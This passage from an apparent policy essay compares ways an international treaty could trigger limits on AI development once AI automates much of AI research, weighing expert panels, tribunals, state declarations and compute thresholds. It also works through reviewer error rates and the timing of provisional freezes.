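The draft is weaker against a run that a government hides. A technical body coordinates the monitoring, but it answers to a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Each can veto the technical body's decisions. The council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, and nothing in the article on inspections stops a member from blocking an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by protecting whistleblowers and by giving both countries' intelligence services everything the technical body learns.

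Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the other end of such a treaty, the conditions for relaxing limits. Finke judges them by four criteria and suggests weighing them in this order:

1. Accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the real risk even when companies try to satisfy it artificially.
2. Sovereignty, meaning how much freedom the condition leaves each state.
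3. Verifiability, meaning whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
4. Precedent in earlier treaties.

No condition does well on all four criteria. Finke rates progress in safety research and public preparedness high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability, while a fixed expiry date is easy to verify but indicates little about the risk. Withdrawal for "extraordinary events" leaves states the most freedom but scores low on both accuracy and verifiability. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could defeat a condition based on the absence of AI accidents by causing an accident.

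Finke recommends that a new expert organization propose the conditions and that the governments in the treaty agree on them within five years. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Because an extension also needs agreement, a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to end.

Finke assumes that the parties already regard AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. Under an activation clause, the leading state has a strong reason to dispute any ambiguous finding, so verifiability should probably rank higher than third.

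### The developing state decides

The simplest trigger leaves the decision to the state where the developer works:

> Each party shall apply Part II once it considers that a developer in its territory has reached the milestone.

Governments have serious reasons to want this wording. A country could lose a major industry and a military advantage if its AI research were limited, and foreign officials who imposed the limits by mistake would not answer to its voters. Inspectors who can confirm that a company has reached the milestone may also learn how it got there. Finke adds that governments' views of AI are likely to change quickly, and that governments are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. If the United States or China refused to join, the treaty would not cover many of the developers it was written for.

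These reasons support giving a government control over secrets, some choice in how it applies the limits, and a right to withdraw. They are weaker grounds for letting it decide whether the milestone has been reached. Lauterpacht's objection to the French reservation applies more strongly here than to most security exceptions, because a leading state could avoid ever applying Part II by never declaring that the milestone had been reached.

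Governments have also accepted outside checks when they sufficiently feared what could happen without them. Finke attributes the inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. Governments may or may not come to fear automated AI research as much, and a treaty drafted before they do may have to begin with only reporting duties.

### Any party may declare

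A treaty could instead give every party the power to start the limits:

> Part II applies to all parties ten days after any party notifies the others, with its evidence, that a developer has reached the milestone.

The leading state could no longer prevent activation by keeping quiet. But a state with no advanced developers could stop everyone else's developers with almost no harm to itself, and could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Rebalancing might discourage such abuse in trade, but it would not help much here, because a state without AI companies has little AI development to lose in return.

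The declaring state may also lack good evidence. Satellites can detect a large data center, but they can't show what share of the research inside is done by AI. The best evidence might come from a spy or an employee whom the state would not want to expose. Drafters could reduce false declarations by requiring two states to act together, or by limiting how many declarations each state may make. Scher and colleagues cap inspections of suspected sites at twenty a year in any one country.

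Their draft also lets an individual state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project take protective action, including sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The council reviews the action afterwards, which is a poor safeguard when nobody can reverse the damage. Letting a state make a declaration on its own evidence is much easier to defend if the declaration triggers only a short freeze or an inspection.

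### Experts find the facts and governments decide

This design separates the measurement from the political decision, much as the GATT does when the IMF reports on a country's reserves:

> Within 30 days of each quarterly report, the technical panel shall find whether a developer has reached the milestone. A positive finding activates Part II after 14 days unless three-quarters of the parties reject it.

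The voting rule matters as much as the choice of experts. If activation needed everyone's consent, the leading state could block it. Governments once blocked GATT panel reports this way, and either council member could block a decision under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The sample clause works more like the WTO's rule for adopting reports, but with a lower bar for rejection, so governments can stop a plainly mistaken finding.

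The experts need a narrow question. Finke warns that if states ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, the states may disagree with the council about which dangers matter or how cautious to be. The panel's answer would be easier to defend if the treaty asked whether AI had completed half of a developer's research tasks with only general supervision. Governments could argue about the consequences of that finding without disputing the number.

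A technical panel would need access to evidence even to answer a narrow question. Unlike the IMF in India's case, it would not already have the figures. If it relied on voluntary cooperation, it would get the least information in the most important cases, so the treaty would have to give it the right to see logs and unreleased models.

### A tribunal reviews the answer

Judges could decide disputes over the reports:

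> Any party may ask the tribunal to decide whether another party's report is correct. The tribunal shall make its own finding of fact within 60 days, and may draw adverse conclusions if a party withholds evidence.

Each part of this wording responds to a problem in earlier cases. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court would not assume the worst when Britain withheld its naval orders, so the clause allows the tribunal to assume the worst when a state withholds evidence. The clause also requires the tribunal to find the facts itself, because if it asked only whether a report was plausible, the leading state could choose the most favorable of several defensible measurements. The treaty would also need reserve judges, or a government could stop the tribunal from working by blocking appointments.

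A tribunal is well suited to deciding what "reached" means and whether both sides had a fair hearing, but less suited to measuring AI. Judges would be no better at choosing among METR's three conflicting time horizons for a single model than the experts they called. They would be most useful reviewing a technical panel's work. A tribunal also acts only when somebody complains, so it cannot catch a milestone that no other party suspects has been reached.

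### A measurable proxy activates the duty

Drafters might try to avoid the argument by choosing something easy to count:

> Part II applies to a party from the day a developer in its territory trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

With a trigger based on a computation threshold, no government would have to admit anything, and inspectors could check chips and electricity use without reading a company's research. Drafters would still have to agree on a number. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed international thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

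Any fixed number also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a developer could build a model as capable as the original threshold model with about 10²⁵ calculations, and the clause would not apply. Their draft tries to slow this by restricting research on algorithms, which many governments would find harder to accept than a limit on computing power. Some researchers would review thresholds every couple of months, but someone must then set the new number, and the leading state has the same reason to resist lowering it as to deny that the milestone has been reached.

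The proxy is also weak for an AI research milestone because a company can automate much more of its research by running existing models on more tasks, without training a larger one. A threshold based on the share of research done by AI would fit the milestone better, but the company could manipulate it more easily.

| Design | Abuse | Missed triggers | Secrecy | Speed | Willingness to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
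| Developing state decides | Few false declarations | Many | Well protected | Immediate, if the state is willing | High |
| Any party declares | High risk of hostile declarations | Few, if rivals have evidence | May expose sources | Days | Low among leading states |
| Experts find, governments decide | Moderate, depends on appointments and voting | Few, with full access | Experts see sensitive data | Weeks | Moderate |
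| Tribunal reviews | Low | Those nobody challenges | Judges and perhaps rivals see evidence | Months or years without deadlines | Moderate to low |
| Automatic proxy | Developers stay just below the number | More as the proxy ages | Fairly well protected | Immediate | Moderate, easier with a high threshold |

### How often the judges would be wrong

Using several reviewers can reduce the risk of a mistake, but the effect depends on how many must agree. As a hypothetical example, suppose that independent reviewers assess the leading developer every three months. Each reviewer has an 80 percent chance of detecting the milestone if the developer has reached it, and a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm if it has not.

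If either of two reviewers can activate the limits, the rule misses a true milestone only when both reviewers miss it. If each independently misses 20 percent of true milestones, both miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so the rule catches 96 percent. When no milestone has been reached, each reviewer has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm, so the chance that at least one does is 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 1 percent but catches only 64 percent of true milestones.

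Now suppose one reviewer works for the leading state's government and reports a true milestone only 30 percent of the time. The last column shows how each rule would perform.

| Rule | True milestone detected | False alarm | Detected with one reluctant reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 96% | 19% | 86% |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% | 24% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 73.6% |

If both must agree, the reluctant reviewer nearly has a veto. With a 24 percent chance of detection at each quarterly assessment, the limits would start on average more than nine months after the first assessment that could have detected the milestone. The real delay would probably be longer, because a reviewer who is reluctant at one assessment is likely to be reluctant at the next.

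The either-of-two rule has the opposite weakness, which is that it is prone to false alarms. If one reviewer worked for a hostile rival and raised false alarms half the time, the rule would produce a false alarm in 55 percent of assessments, compared with 10 percent under the two-of-three rule. Even with honest reviewers, the either-of-two rule would have a 57 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year of quarterly assessments. The two-of-three rule limits the damage from one reviewer biased in either direction, if the third reviewer is independent of both governments.

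These figures hold only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same company data, and the company has left out its best unreleased model, they will probably all miss the milestone. If shared evidence always led them to the same verdict, every rule would detect 80 percent of milestones and raise false alarms 10 percent of the time, the same as a single reviewer. If it did so in half of all assessments and they judged independently in the rest, the either-of-two rule would detect 88 percent instead of 96. A third reviewer who reads the same report therefore adds less than one who interviews staff or checks how the company is using its chips.

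### Thirty-one months and provisional activation

Ukraine's case against Russia took about 31 months from the request for consultations to the panel's report. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double almost eight times in 31 months, growing more than two-hundredfold. If AI could complete eight-hour tasks at the time of the request, it could complete tasks of about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, by the time of the report. The trend may not last that long, but even if the doubling time were seven months, the increase would be about twentyfold.

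Automated research could shorten the available time further. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. They stress that the estimate is uncertain and assumes no other bottleneck appears. If it is even roughly right, a procedure that takes months needs to begin well before full automation, so drafters should set the milestone at partial automation.

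Strict deadlines would help. Scher and colleagues would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to answer it. The planned EU–Swiss safeguard clause gives arbitrators six months. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would nearly triple if it kept doubling every four months. A tribunal can't work much faster without giving up the hearings and expert evidence that make its findings worth having.

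Provisional activation, like the interim measures in the Swiss clause, takes effect on limited evidence and leaves the full decision for later. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a computing threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Task lengths would grow by only about a fifth in that time. The draft doesn't make clear whether a council member could defeat the purpose by using its general veto within the thirty days.

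For a research milestone, a clause might read:

> If any one reviewer finds that a developer has reached the milestone, all parties shall, for 60 days, freeze the computing power that their developers use for automated AI research, preserve all records and admit inspectors. The tribunal shall confirm or cancel the finding within that time.

This would use the sensitive either-of-two rule for a short freeze and a stricter rule for lasting limits. A false alarm would slow research for two months instead of halting it indefinitely. But Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a 60-day freeze that bound only American companies could erase more than a quarter of that lead. The sample clause therefore applies to every party's developers. It would still need a limit on repeated alarms over the same evidence.

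Drafters also have to say what happens if the tribunal misses its deadline. The leading state gains by withholding documents until day 60 if the freeze then lapses, and a rival gains by prolonging the case if the freeze continues. The treaty could extend the freeze past the deadline only while the leading state is withholding evidence. The tribunal could usually establish this from its own record of requests and replies, without first settling how much of the research AI was doing.
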